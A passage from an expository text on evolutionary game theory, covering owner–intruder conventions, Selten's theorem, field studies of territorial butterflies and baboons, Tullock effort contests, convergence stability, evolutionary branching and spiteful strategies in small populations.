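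Maynard Smith and Parker called a convention "paradoxical" if the animal with less to gain, or the weaker fighter, wins. If owners always yield, every successful intruder becomes an owner and must give way to the next arrival. Geritz repeats Maynard Smith's one example, a social spider. A spider driven from its refuge darts into another web, whose owner darts into a third, and so on.

Small differences in fighting ability help to explain why such cases are rare. Suppose owners win 60 per cent of serious fights, with V and C as before. Both conventions are still ESSs. The paradoxical one fails only when owners win at least two thirds of fights, because an owner then loses nothing by fighting back. But Bourgeois is now easier to reach. In a population that plays Hawk half the time in either role, residents average 0.5, a Bourgeois mutant 0.65 and a paradoxical mutant 0.35. Selection therefore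 favours Bourgeois from the first mutant onwards and removes the paradoxical convention. Maynard Smith and Parker reached the same conclusion for waiting contests in which the owner has more to gain.

Parker and Rubenstein (1981), in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, also showed that either convention is an ESS only if the "reserve strategy", what an animal does when it actually fights, is damaging enough. When a population always respects the convention, animals normally never use their reserve strategy, so an owner that would fight feebly does as well as one that would fight hard until intruders start to attack.

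### Selten's theorem

The loss of the mixed ESS in Hawk–Dove is an instance of a general result. The economist Reinhard Selten proved in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1978, published in a journal in 1980) that no mixed strategy can be an ESS if opponents always hold different roles. Geritz's version of the proof needs only the two ESS conditions.

Write E₁(x, y) for the payoff in role 1 of playing x against an opponent who plays y in role 2, and E₂(y, x) for that opponent's payoff. Let the resident strategy be p = (x, y), meaning x in role 1 and y in role 2. Take a mutant q = (x, w) that behaves like the resident in role 1 and differs only in role 2. Averaging over the two roles gives:

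E(p, p) = ½E₁(x, y) + ½E₂(y, x)

E(q, p) = ½E₁(x, y) + ½E₂(w, x)

E(p, q) = ½E₁(x, w) + ½E₂(y, x)

E(q, q) = ½E₁(x, w) + ½E₂(w, x)

Subtract the second line from the first, and the fourth from the third. Both differences come to the same amount:

E(p, p) − E(q, p) = E(p, q) − E(q, q) = ½[E₂(y, x) − E₂(w, x)]

The mutation affects behaviour only in role 2, and the opponent is then in role 1, where mutants and residents act alike. The resident's payoff advantage over the mutant is therefore the same whether the opponent is a resident or another mutant. If the mutant does as well as the resident against residents, it also does as well against mutants, so the resident fails the tie-breaking condition.

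An ESS therefore cannot tie with any mutant that changes its behaviour in only one role. Each half of the strategy must be the only best reply to the other half. A mutant that changes its behaviour in both roles then does worse than p in both, so p is a strict equilibrium. Every strict equilibrium is an ESS in any game, so in these games the two concepts coincide. Strict equilibria are always pure, which gives Selten's result.

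This changes one result from the game without roles. With V = C = 4, always Hawk was still an ESS there because a Hawk does better than a Dove against a Dove. In the game with roles, a mutant that plays Dove only as an intruder does exactly as well as the residents, because as an intruder it meets only owners that play Hawk, and both it and the residents earn 0 against them. Bourgeois has the same weakness, since an intruder facing a Hawk earns 0 whether it yields or fights. Geritz concludes that the game has no ESS when V equals C.

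### When both animals can be in the same position

Selten's condition concerns the animals' information. It allows an animal to be uncertain about its opponent's role, provided that the two never have the same role. If both can have the same role, a mutant that behaves differently in that role can meet another mutant doing the same, and a mixed ESS becomes possible again.

Maynard Smith and Parker's model of size assessment shows how. Animals come in two equally common sizes, and the larger always wins a serious fight. Each animal judges whether its opponent is larger, smaller or equal, and is right two thirds of the time. If an injury does twice as much harm as the prize does good, as with V = 2 and C = 4, the ESS is to attack an opponent that seems smaller, yield to one that seems larger, and attack one time in five when the opponent seems equal. Two opponents can both judge themselves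 equal, so an animal that attacks more readily in that situation will sometimes face another doing the same. Serious fights also return, because two opponents can each think the other is smaller.

### Matching pennies between two roles

If a game between distinct roles has only a mixed equilibrium, then by Selten's theorem it has no ESS. In matching pennies, the simplest example, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the opponent if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ. Each individual is the matcher in half its games and the mismatcher in the rest.

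No pure strategy is stable. If everyone shows heads in both roles, a mutant that shows tails only as mismatcher wins in both. Once that mutant has taken over, matchers do better by switching to tails. Mismatchers then do better by switching to heads, and matchers by switching back to heads, which returns the population to its starting point. The only equilibrium is to show heads half the time in each role. It earns 0 against every strategy. Every strategy also earns 0 against itself, because it wins in one role what it loses in the other. Every mutant therefore ties with the equilibrium on both conditions, so the equilibrium is only neutrally stable.

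To see what happens over time, let x be the share of the population that shows heads as matcher and y the share that shows heads as mismatcher. If the behaviours in the two roles are statistically independent, the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)

The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant along any path, so the population follows a closed loop around the equilibrium. After a small disturbance it neither returns to the equilibrium nor moves further away, although x and y each average one half over a full loop.

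*The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games* (Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund, 1989) works out the dynamics for every game with two roles and two actions in each. Matching pennies and a model of mantis shrimps both belong to a special class in which all the paths close even without independence. In the shrimp model, a shrimp that has just shed its shell may bluff or flee, and an intruder may attack or withdraw.

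They found a different pattern in a game between male and female birds that Richard Dawkins proposed in 1976. When males are faithful, females do best to mate without a long courtship. When females do that, males do best to desert. Desertion makes it worthwhile for females to insist on a long courtship, and faithful males then do best again, so the population cycles. In half of the possible population states, the cycles shrink towards a line of equilibria, while in the other half they grow, and the population stays close to one pure type for longer on each circuit. Chance can push a population along the line from the first half into the second, and eventually eliminates some of the types. Gaunersdorfer and colleagues expect one type to take over, but nobody can predict which. If separate genes control the two roles and recombine in each generation, the two behaviours become independent and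 the population settles into closed loops, as in matching pennies.

The static definition and the dynamics agree better in games between roles than in symmetric games, where some strategies that are not ESSs still attract the population. Cressman and Apaloo report that when each role has its own evolving population, a state recovers from every small disturbance under the replicator equation only if it is a strict equilibrium. But they find this result unsatisfactory because it makes the ESS so restrictive. Selten proposed a weaker concept, the limit ESS.

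### Baboons and butterflies

Maynard Smith and Parker's clearest evidence that ownership settles contests came from Hans Kummer's experiment on hamadryas baboons, a species in which a male keeps one or more females permanently. Kummer put a male with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched. When the second male entered the enclosure, he avoided conflict and left the female with the first. Kummer later reversed the two males' roles with another female, and again the male who had been with her first kept her.

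The reversal makes it hard to explain the result by one male's greater strength. It does not show that both males valued the female equally, and Maynard Smith and Parker pointed out that the owner had already put effort into winning her over. In later tests on a captive colony, middle- and low-ranking males respected a pair more when the female strongly preferred her current partner. Such a female would be worth little to a rival, since she would need constant herding and might leave.

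Maynard Smith and Parker also had an unpublished result from Gilbert on swallowtail butterflies in California. Males hold hilltops where females come to mate, and an intruding male normally leaves without a long contest. Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping each in darkness on the other's days. After two weeks he released both there on the same day, and they fought a long and physically damaging contest.

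Nick Davies's study of speckled wood butterflies in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, made the idea famous. Males defend patches of sunlight on the forest floor and wait there for females. In *Revisiting Davies 1978*, an interview with Sridhar (2018), Davies said he didn't yet know Maynard Smith and Parker's theory and had not set out to test it. He spent late July and August 1976 in the wood and marked several hundred butterflies. When he removed an owner, a male from the canopy always took over the patch. When he then released the original owner, the newcomer won every time, even if he had held the patch for only a few minutes and the other male for hours. The contests were spiral flights that lasted a few seconds.

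Davies tested whether time in the net had weakened the former owners by releasing some onto empty patches, where they quickly settled again. In five cases he also managed to slip a second male onto an occupied patch unnoticed. When the two apparent owners met, they fought far longer and harder than usual, but in his excitement Davies forgot to record who won.

Later observations contradicted the main result. Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, filmed males of the same species and saw aggressive contests, which averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days and became shorter later in the season. When an owner left his patch for a while and another male moved in, the owner usually won it back after a contest in the air. This is especially strong evidence against the convention because the owners had left on their own,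 without being netted. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, then ran experiments on two populations and ruled out ownership as an arbitrary cue in this species.

Davies now thinks he accepted the arbitrary convention as an explanation too quickly. He still believes that the intruders he observed gave up early because patches became vacant so often that most males eventually got one, which made a fight not worth the trouble. In his view, contests escalate where patches are scarcer.

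### Stronger owners, or owners with more to lose

If owners win because they are better fighters, a returning owner should usually beat the newcomer, as Wickman and Wiklund saw. Kemp and Wiklund support a version of this explanation, suggesting that naturally aggressive males accumulate as owners and that winning makes them more likely to win again. They also tested and rejected an earlier idea, that the warmer male wins and that the net had cooled Davies's males. In *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly*, more active speckled wood males won more of their contests, while age and body form made little difference. The males in that study had never fought over a territory before, so earlier victories cannot explain the more active males' success.

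Strength in the ordinary sense is a less convincing explanation for butterflies in general. Takeuchi's (2016) review, *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, found that owners are larger than intruders in some species, smaller in at least one, and no different in size in several others, including the speckled wood.

The other explanation is that owners value the site more and so persist for longer. A sunlit patch does have value. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, put virgin females in a large enclosure with one sunlit patch, the male that owned it and a male without a patch. Owners got about twice as many matings, mainly because males most often discovered females when the females flew through the sunlight. In an outdoor cage experiment that Leimar and McNamara describe, males that had recently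 met females near a territory persisted longer in contests and were more likely to win. The owner's advantage in that experiment depended on his experience of the site, which would not matter under an arbitrary convention.

Great tits provide a more direct test, because a territory should become more valuable to a bird as the bird gets to know it. Krebs removed pairs from their territories, let other pairs move in, and released the original pairs after different lengths of time. He reported in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)* that the newcomers were more likely to win the longer they had been there. Davies had expected the same result from his butterflies. He later suggested that the butterflies differ from the tits because a patch of sunlight moves across the forest floor during the day, so an owner never gets to know one place well.

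Takeuchi doubts that the butterflies are fighting over ownership. They have no weapons, and a male may be unable to tell the sex of another butterfly in flight. On this view, each male chases the other in the hope that it is a receptive female, and the first to give up leaves the patch. Males that have held a patch longer tend to chase longer, and Takeuchi suggests they do so because they have reduced the risks of a long chase, such as being caught by a predator. Neither male would then be playing the kind of contest strategy that Maynard Smith and Parker analysed.

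## Contests decided by effort: testing a mutant one small step away

In the games so far, an animal picks from a short list of actions, such as attacking or leaving. Many contests depend instead on how much effort each side makes, such as how long it calls or how much energy it spends chasing a rival. In a payoff table, a strategy that resists very different mutants also resists those close to it. When a trait varies by degrees, resisting one kind of mutant doesn't guarantee resisting the other. A population can resist every small change in effort and still lose to a mutant that gives up altogether. A trait value can also resist all mutants even though selection leads nearby populations away from it.

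### The contest

Members of a large population meet in random pairs and compete for a prize worth V. Each animal spends some effort, measured in the same units of reproductive success as the prize, and pays for it whether it wins or loses. An animal that spends x against an opponent that spends y wins with probability x^r/(x^r + y^r), so its expected payoff is

E(x, y) = V x^r/(x^r + y^r) − x

If neither animal makes any effort, each wins half the time. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to model political lobbying. The number r measures how decisive a difference in effort is. An animal that makes twice as much effort as its opponent wins two thirds of the time if r = 1 and four fifths of the time if r = 2. As r grows without limit, the contest approaches one in which the animal that makes more effort always wins.

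In a large population, a mutant gains nothing by harming its opponent. It would gain if it had only a few rivals, so the stable effort is then higher than the equilibrium effort. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, found that this difference disappears as the number of players grows.

### The derivative condition

Suppose that all residents spend y. As a mutant raises its own effort x, its payoff changes at the rate

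∂E/∂x = rV x^(r−1) y^r/(x^r + y^r)² − 1

The first term is the extra share of the prize that a little more effort wins, and the 1 is what that effort costs. For a mutant that spends almost the same as the residents, x is close to y and the rate is approximately

rV/(4y) − 1

If residents spend less than rV/4, this rate is positive, and a mutant that spends slightly more than they do has an advantage. If they spend more than rV/4, a mutant that spends slightly less has the advantage. The derivative condition therefore leaves one candidate:

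x* = rV/4

A slope of zero could mark either the top of a hill or the bottom of a valley, so the second derivative has to be checked too. At x* it equals −4/(rV), which is negative for every positive r. The residents are at a peak of the mutant's payoff, at least among efforts close to their own. A mutant that spends a small amount h more or less than x* loses about

2h²/(rV)

The loss is second order in the size of the step: a step half as large costs about a quarter as much.

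### What a small step costs

With V = 100 and r = 1, the candidate is 25. Residents win half their contests and earn 50 − 25 = 25. A mutant that spends 26 wins 26/51 of its contests, so the extra unit of effort brings in only 0.98 more of the prize and the mutant earns about 24.98. Other mutants do as follows against the residents:

| Mutant's effort | Chance of winning | Payoff | Loss compared with a resident |
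|---|---|---|---|
| 25.1 | 50.1% | 24.9998 | 0.0002 |
| 26 | 51.0% | 24.98 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 54.5% | 24.55 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 66.7% | 16.67 | 8.33 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 25 |

For r = 1, the exact loss is (x − 25)²/(x + 25). This is positive for every effort other than 25, so 25 is the only best reply to itself. It is a strict equilibrium and therefore an ESS.

Selection against close mutants is nevertheless much weaker here than at the strict equilibria of the Hawk–Dove game, where the loss was proportional to the deviation. Here a mutant one tenth as far from the residents loses about a hundredth as much. But unlike at the mixed equilibrium of Hawk–Dove, the disadvantage does not shrink as the mutant becomes rarer.

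In fact, the disadvantage is the same at every share of the population. The payoffs of the two contestants always add up to V − x − y, because one of them gets the prize and both pay. For a resident effort p and a mutant effort q, this gives

E(p, q) − E(q, q) = [V − p − q − E(q, p)] − [V/2 − q] = V/2 − p − E(q, p)

Residents earn V/2 − p against each other, so the right side is E(p, p) − E(q, p). A resident therefore outscores a mutant by the same amount whether the opponent is a mutant or a resident. A mutant that ties with the residents on the first-order condition also ties on the tie-breaking condition, so only a strict equilibrium can be an ESS of this contest, as in the games between owners and intruders.

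### When giving up beats the residents

The second derivative covers only efforts close to x*, so finding out whether a distant effort does better requires following the whole payoff curve. If r is at most 1, each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of winning than the one before, so the curve has a single peak at x*. If r is greater than 1, the first few units add almost nothing to that chance. Against residents who spend x*, a mutant's payoff then starts at zero, falls as it spends a little, rises to a peak at x* and falls again, so the only other effort that could be best is zero.

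A mutant that spends nothing earns 0 against residents, while the residents earn V/2 − rV/4 against each other. The comparison depends on whether r is above or below 2. With V = 100:

| r | Candidate effort x* | Residents' payoff | Loss from a step of 1 | Payoff from giving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | about 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | about 0.02 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | about 0.013 | 0 |
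| 2 | 50 | 0 | about 0.01 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 62.5 | −12.5 | about 0.008 | 0 |

At r = 2.5, two residents each spend 62.5, or 125 together, on a prize worth 100. A mutant that spends 61.5 or 63.5 does slightly worse than they do. One that spends 30 does much worse, earning about −16.2, because it still spends a lot and rarely wins. A mutant gains only if it spends less than about 15.4, and it gains most by spending nothing, which earns it 12.5 more than a resident. Before accepting an effort as stable, Gu and colleagues check the second derivative and also compare residents with a mutant that spends nothing.

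No other single effort works when r is above 2. If an animal wins with probability w and its effort is at a peak of its payoff, the derivative condition implies that its effort is rVw(1 − w). Its expected winnings, Vw, are at least this large only if w is at least 1 − 1/r. With r above 2, each contestant would have to win more than half the time, which is impossible. It is also not an equilibrium for one animal to compete while its opponent makes no effort, since the competing animal could win just as surely with less effort. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) uses this argument to rule out a pure equilibrium for any number of contestants, provided r is above 2 for all of them, even if it differs between them.

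At exactly r = 2, residents who spend 50 earn 0, and so does a mutant that gives up. Against such a mutant, a resident wins 100 and spends 50, while another mutant wins half the time and spends nothing. Both earn 50, so they are still tied, and spending 50 is only neutrally stable. Mutants that give up can therefore increase by chance. Once they make up 5 per cent of the population, they and the residents each earn 2.5 on average, but a third type that spends 1 earns about 4, because it beats every opponent that spends nothing.

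### Randomised effort when r is above 2

Economists had known since 1994 that the contest has a symmetric mixed equilibrium for every finite r above 2, but not what it looked like. Ewerhart (2014), in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, showed that contestants randomise over infinitely many separate effort levels that approach zero. With V = 100 and r = 2.5, they spend 55.6 with probability 0.887, 7.2 with probability 0.093, 1.4 with probability 0.016, and smaller amounts the rest of the time.

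Every effort that contestants use must earn the same against the mixture, so if they used a continuous range of efforts, the payoff curve would be flat over that range. Ewerhart proved that a curve flat over even a short stretch of positive efforts would have to be flat everywhere, which is impossible because very high efforts always lose more than the prize is worth. The levels are therefore separate, and efforts between them do worse. Ewerhart describes the disadvantage of being "halfhearted", since an effort between the two highest levels is too low to beat a determined opponent and higher than necessary against one that makes little effort.

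The list has no lowest positive level. Against the mixture, an animal at the lowest level would win at most half the time, whatever its opponent spent. By the formula above, its effort would be at least r/2 times its expected winnings. When r is greater than 2, that effort would exceed its expected winnings, so it would do better to give up. The mixture cannot give zero effort a positive probability either, because a tiny effort would then win the whole prize against opponents that spent nothing.

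Contestants earn zero on average, so together they spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth. At r = 2.5, both choose 55.6 in about 79 per cent of contests, and in those contests their combined spending exceeds the value of the prize. Ewerhart (2024), in *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest*, has since proved that the two-player contest has exactly one equilibrium in randomised strategies.

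This equilibrium is not an ESS. The equality between the two margins also holds for mixed strategies, since their payoffs are averages. A mutant that always spends 55.6 earns 0 against residents who randomise, as residents do against each other. Against an opponent that always spends 55.6, the mutant and a resident both earn −5.6. The tie-breaking condition therefore fails, and the mixture is only neutrally stable, like the equilibrium of matching pennies. The contest has one ESS when r is below 2 and none when r is 2 or more.

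### Would a population reach the stable effort?

The tests so far assume that residents already spend x*. To find out whether evolution would lead them to x*, theorists often follow a population through a series of small mutations. Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1998), in *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching of the evolutionary tree*, assume asexual reproduction and mutations so rare that the population settles before the next one arrives. If a slightly different mutant can invade, it usually replaces the residents. The population therefore moves in whichever direction increases a mutant's payoff.

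In the effort contest, this process always leads to x*. With V = 100 and r = 1, residents who spend 20 earn 30 each, while a mutant that spends 21 earns 30.22. Residents who spend 30 earn 20 each, while a mutant that spends 29 earns 20.15. The population therefore moves towards 25 from either side. When it starts below 25, everyone's payoff declines, because each mutant gains by spending slightly more than the others but loses that advantage once the others match it.

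The same happens when r = 2.5. Residents who spend 50 earn nothing, but a mutant that spends 51 earns 0.24, so small mutations keep raising effort until it reaches 62.5. At that effort, any animal would do better by giving up. Leimar and McNamara make the general point that a realistic endpoint must resist all mutants, near and far, and attract populations that start close to it. An effort of 62.5 attracts nearby populations but does not resist mutants that give up.

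A trait value is convergence stable if selection moves a population toward it through small steps. Ilan Eshel and Uzi Motro pointed out in 1981 that this property differs from resistance to mutants, and Eshel developed the idea in 1983. Maynard Smith credited Eshel and Alan Grafen with independently noticing the problem, which they had found in examples such as sex ratios and investment in a competitive trait.

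### A value that resists mutants but repels populations

Cressman and Apaloo illustrate the difference with a simple payoff:

E(x, y) = ax² + bxy

Here x and y are numbers close to zero, and they can be positive or negative, like differences from a standard body size. Against residents at 0, a mutant at x earns ax² and the residents earn 0. Zero is therefore a strict equilibrium if a is negative. For residents at some other value y, the comparison is

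E(x, y) − E(y, y) = (x − y)[a(x + y) + by]

If x is close to y, the bracket is approximately (2a + b)y. When 2a + b is negative, mutants slightly closer to zero than the residents do better, and the population approaches zero. When it is positive, mutants slightly further from zero do better, and the population moves away.

Take a = −1 and b = 3. A mutant at 0.1 among residents at 0 earns −0.01, so it dies out. But if all residents are at 0.1, they earn 0.02, while a mutant at 0.11 earns 0.0209 and a mutant at 0.09 earns 0.0189. The larger mutant spreads, and the population keeps moving until it reaches the largest possible value. A population starting at −0.1 would move to the smallest possible value instead. No mutant can invade a population at 0, but a population that starts at any other value moves away from 0.

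The example applies more generally because, near any value where the derivative condition holds, smooth payoffs behave like ax² + bxy, apart from terms that do not affect the comparison between resident and mutant. For the effort contest, with x and y measured from x*, a = −2/(rV) and b = 0, so both local conditions hold for every r.

### Evolutionary branching

When a = 1 and b = −3, residents at 0.1 earn −0.02, while a mutant at 0.09 earns −0.0189 and one at 0.11 earns −0.0209. Small mutations therefore bring the population towards 0. But once everyone is at 0, residents earn 0, while a mutant at 0.1 or −0.1 earns 0.01. The population has evolved to a point where any nearby mutant earns more than the residents.

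Neither of these mutants takes over the whole population. As the mutant at 0.1 becomes more common, its members meet each other more often, so its payoff falls. Once it makes up a third of the population, it earns the same as the residents at 0. A mutant at −0.1 then earns 0.02 and spreads. Eventually half the population is at 0.1 and half at −0.1, each earning 0.01 on average, and the original type, still earning 0, disappears.

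The two groups then move apart. Mutants at 0.11 or −0.11 earn 0.0121 when rare, more than either group, while a mutant at 0.05 earns only 0.0025. If the trait can range from −1 to 1, the groups end up at those limits. They remain equally common because whichever becomes rarer does better. Geritz and colleagues named this process evolutionary branching. They showed that near a branching point, only mutants outside the range between the two existing types can invade, and that the type left in the middle dies out after each invasion.

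Cressman and Apaloo object to an older name for such points, "evolutionarily stable minima", because it causes confusion with the ESS. They describe a model of competing animals in which branching continues indefinitely. Each animal's trait determines which resources it uses, resources are most plentiful in the middle of the range, and animals with similar traits compete most. No matter how many types are present, the population settles at an equilibrium where each type does worse than mutants close to it, so further branching is possible. If the resources cover a wider range than the competition does, the traits eventually form a bell-shaped distribution.

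Branching can also divide a population into animals that cooperate and animals that do not. Henriques, Ito and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of evolving phenotype distributions on evolutionary diversification*, consider the case of two tasks. The population may split into two groups that each do one task, or into one group that does both and another that does neither. They found that which split occurs depends partly on how the two traits vary in the population beforehand.

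### Continuously stable and neighbourhood invader strategies

Eshel called a value x* a continuously stable strategy if it is a strict equilibrium and nearby populations evolve towards it. The second condition means that if almost everyone plays a value x close to x*, a mutant sufficiently close to x does better than the residents only if it is closer to x* than they are. In the quadratic example, both a and 2a + b must be negative. *Continuous stability and evolutionary convergence* (Eshel, Motro and Sansone, 1997) modelled long-term evolution with random mutations and found that, if the mutations are small, a value is dynamically stable exactly when it is continuously stable. For a single trait, this result hardly depends on how the mutations are distributed.

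Joseph Apaloo proposed a different condition in 1997. A value x* is a neighbourhood invader strategy if a few individuals playing it can invade a population at any nearby value x, which requires E(x*, x) > E(x, x). A strict equilibrium, by contrast, keeps nearby mutants out when it is common. In the quadratic example, 0 is a neighbourhood invader if a + b is negative. The branching point above meets this condition, even though mutants on both sides can invade it.

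These conditions are closely related. If a share ε of the population plays x and everyone else plays 0, the advantage of those who play 0 is

(1 − ε)(−ax²) + ε[−(a + b)x²] = −(a + εb)x²

For a strict equilibrium, this must be positive when mutants are very rare. A continuously stable strategy must also have the advantage when mutants make up half the population, since a + b/2 is negative exactly when 2a + b is. A neighbourhood invader must have the advantage when nearly everyone plays x. Cressman and Apaloo show that the same correspondence holds for smooth payoffs in general, apart from borderline cases.

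These distinctions disappear in games with a payoff table, because an animal's payoff is linear in its own strategy and so has no ax² term near a mixed equilibrium. In the Hawk–Dove game, with strategies measured from V/C, a is 0 and b is −C/2. The advantage is positive at every ε above zero, so the tie-breaking condition alone was enough to establish stability.

When a is not zero, the three properties can come apart, as these examples show:

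| a | b | Does 0 resist nearby mutants? (a < 0) | Do small steps lead to 0? (2a + b < 0) | Can a few 0s invade a nearby population? (a + b < 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| −2 | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| −1 | 3 | yes | no | no |
| 1 | −3 | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | −3 | no | no | yes |
| 1 | 0 | no | no | no |

Apaloo, Brown and Vincent (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory: ESS, convergence stability, and NIS*, showed that only these six of the eight conceivable combinations are possible, because 2a + b is the sum of a and a + b. Small steps must therefore lead towards a value that both resists nearby mutants and can invade its neighbours, and away from a value that can do neither.

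### When the population contains several types

The strategy 0 is continuously stable when a = −2 and b = 3, but it cannot invade nearby populations. In a population at 0.1, residents get a payoff of 0.01 and a mutant at 0 gets nothing. A mutant at 0.09 gets 0.0108 and spreads, but any mutant below 0.05 does worse than the residents. Each successful mutation covers less than half the remaining distance to zero, so the population keeps getting closer but cannot reach zero in a single jump.

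This matters if intermediate types are missing. Suppose the population contains only animals at 0 and animals at 0.1. Those at 0 have the advantage when they make up more than a third of the population. Below that share, the animals at 0.1 take over, and the population stays at 0.1 unless a mutation produces an intermediate type. Cressman, Hofbauer and Riedel (2005), in *Stability of the Replicator Equation for a Single-Species*, relate continuous stability to populations whose initial range of traits has no gaps, and find that the stronger neighbourhood invader condition is needed if there may be gaps. *Evolutionary and dynamic stability in continuous population games* gives an exact condition for a population whose members all start close to x*, some of them at x* itself. This condition is closely related to Apaloo's and slightly stronger than continuous stability.

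All of this assumes that every animal in the population has a trait close to x*. *On the Dynamic Foundation of Evolutionary Stability in Continuous Models* drops that assumption and allows a small share of animals to have any trait at all. It shows that an ESS, a continuously stable strategy and a neighbourhood invader strategy are then no longer guaranteed to attract the population. In the effort contest with r = 2.5, for example, an effort of 62.5 resists nearby mutants, attracts nearby populations and can invade its neighbours, but the population still moves away from it as soon as a few animals stop competing.

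## Contests within a small population

In a large population every ESS is an equilibrium, because residents and mutants face the same mix of opponents. This isn't true if the n players in one contest make up the whole population. A mutant then competes only against residents, while every resident competes against the mutant. A mutant can do better than the residents by lowering its own payoff, as long as it lowers theirs by more. The first-order condition doesn't rule this out, because it involves only a deviation's effect on the deviating player's own payoff.

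### Relative payoff and spite

*Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) adapted the ESS to small populations. Under its definition, a strategy is stable if a single player who switches to any other strategy earns no more after the switch than the players who keep the original one. Schaffer called the resulting behaviour "spiteful" because players act to reduce their competitors' payoffs as well as to increase their own. The behaviour is more spiteful in smaller populations.

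In the effort contest with two players, a prize of 100 and r = 1, each player spends 25 and earns 25 in equilibrium. If one of them raises its effort to 50, its payoff falls by 8.33 to 16.67, but its rival's falls by 16.67 to 8.33. The more aggressive player is now ahead, so its strategy spreads.

When both players spend 50, neither earns anything. If one drops to 25, it earns 8.33, but its rival earns 16.67. The lower effort therefore can't spread, even though both players would do better if they both adopted it. A player who spends q against a rival who spends 50 falls behind by (q − 50)²/(q + 50), so an effort of 50 is stable against every alternative.

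### The stable effort for n players

Suppose n − 1 residents each spend p and a mutant spends q. The mutant wins with probability

w = q^r/[q^r + (n − 1)p^r]

and each resident wins with probability (1 − w)/(n − 1). The mutant's lead over a resident is

V[w − (1 − w)/(n − 1)] − (q − p) = [n/(n − 1)]Vw − q + constant

where the constant does not depend on q. The mutant's own payoff is Vw − q. A player who maximises its lead therefore behaves like one who maximises its own payoff in a contest for a larger prize, nV/(n − 1).

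At q = p, the probability of winning rises with effort at the rate r(n − 1)/(n²p). In equilibrium, V times this rate equals 1, the cost of a unit of effort, so the equilibrium effort is rV(n − 1)/n². Replacing V with the larger prize gives the stable effort:

x = rV/n

Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov published this result in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Tullock Contests* (2004). With V = 100 and r = 1, the two efforts compare as follows:

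| Players | Equilibrium effort | Stable effort | Total spending in equilibrium | Total spending at the stable effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 |
| 5 | 16 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Hehenkamp and colleagues describe the stable behaviour as "robust in a strong sense". For r = 1 this is easy to check. If k players spend q and the others spend x, each resident is ahead of each mutant by

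k(q − x)²/[V + k(q − x)]

The denominator is the total effort, so the lead is positive however many mutants there are.

### When the population is larger than the contest

Spite is less useful if most residents are in other contests. In a population of N players who form contests of n at random, a resident in a contest meets the mutant with probability (n − 1)/(N − 1). Leininger (2008), in *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests*, gives the stable effort as N/(N − 1) times the equilibrium effort. In two-player contests for a prize of 100 with r = 1, the stable effort is 50 when N = 2, 33.3 when N = 4, 27.8 when N = 10 and 25.3 when N = 100. As N grows, it approaches 25, the ESS of a large population.

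The Hawk–Dove game changes in the same way. Under Schaffer's condition, the stable probability of playing Hawk is (V/C) × N/(N − 2), up to a maximum of 1. With V = 2 and C = 4, animals play Hawk 51 per cent of the time in a population of a hundred, 62.5 per cent in a population of ten, and always in a population of four.

Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, points out that a strategy, such as the half-and-half Hawk–Dove mixture, can meet the usual ESS conditions and still fail at every finite population size. A single pure Hawk earns 1/2 from every resident. Residents also earn 1/2 from each other but lose 1/2 when they meet the Hawk, so the Hawk does better than they do however large the population. Two Hawks also do better than the residents, and three do equally well. The effect is tiny in a large population and vanishes if residents play Hawk slightly more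 often. But a mutant that survives in small numbers can matter if a second kind of mutant arrives that does well against it.

Leininger also asks whether evolution would favour a spiteful attitude if players choose their efforts rationally. Suppose a selfish player, who cares about its own payoff, meets a spiteful one, who cares about the difference between their payoffs. With a prize of 100 and r = 1, the selfish player spends 22.2 and earns 11.1, while the spiteful player spends 44.4 and earns 22.2. The spiteful player therefore has the advantage in a population of two, but not in a very large one, because two selfish players who meet earn 25 each. Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023), in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, prove that mutual spite can only reduce the contestants' actual payoffs.

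### Spending more than the prize is worth

When n players make up the whole population, each spends rV/n, so together they spend rV, which is more than the prize whenever r is above 1. With two players, a prize of 100 and r = 1.5, each spends 75 and loses 25 on average. In equilibrium, no player would lose on average, since any player could avoid a loss by spending nothing. In this example, a player who spends nothing improves its payoff from −25 to 0, but its rival then wins the prize for certain and earns 25, so spending nothing does not spread.

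There is a limit to this. If one player spends nothing, each of the others wins V/(n − 1) on average and spends rV/n. They stay level with or ahead of the player who gave up only if

V/(n − 1) − rV/n ≥ 0, or r ≤ n/(n − 1)

The limit on r is 2 for two players and 1.25 for five, so total spending can reach twice the prize with two players but only 1.25 times the prize with five. As in the large population, zero is the only distant effort that could do better, so a stable single effort exists exactly when r is within the limit. Above the limit, players must randomise. *Is it really Overdissipation?* (Leininger, 2019) finds that in the extreme case where the higher effort always wins, two players each choose an effort uniformly between 0 and twice the prize, so together they spend twice the prize on average.

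Players may not know how many rivals they face. Gu and colleagues let each of n potential contestants take part with a fixed probability and found that the evolutionarily stable effort is still n/(n − 1) times the equilibrium effort. Average total spending exceeds the prize only if r is above 1 and participation is likely enough.

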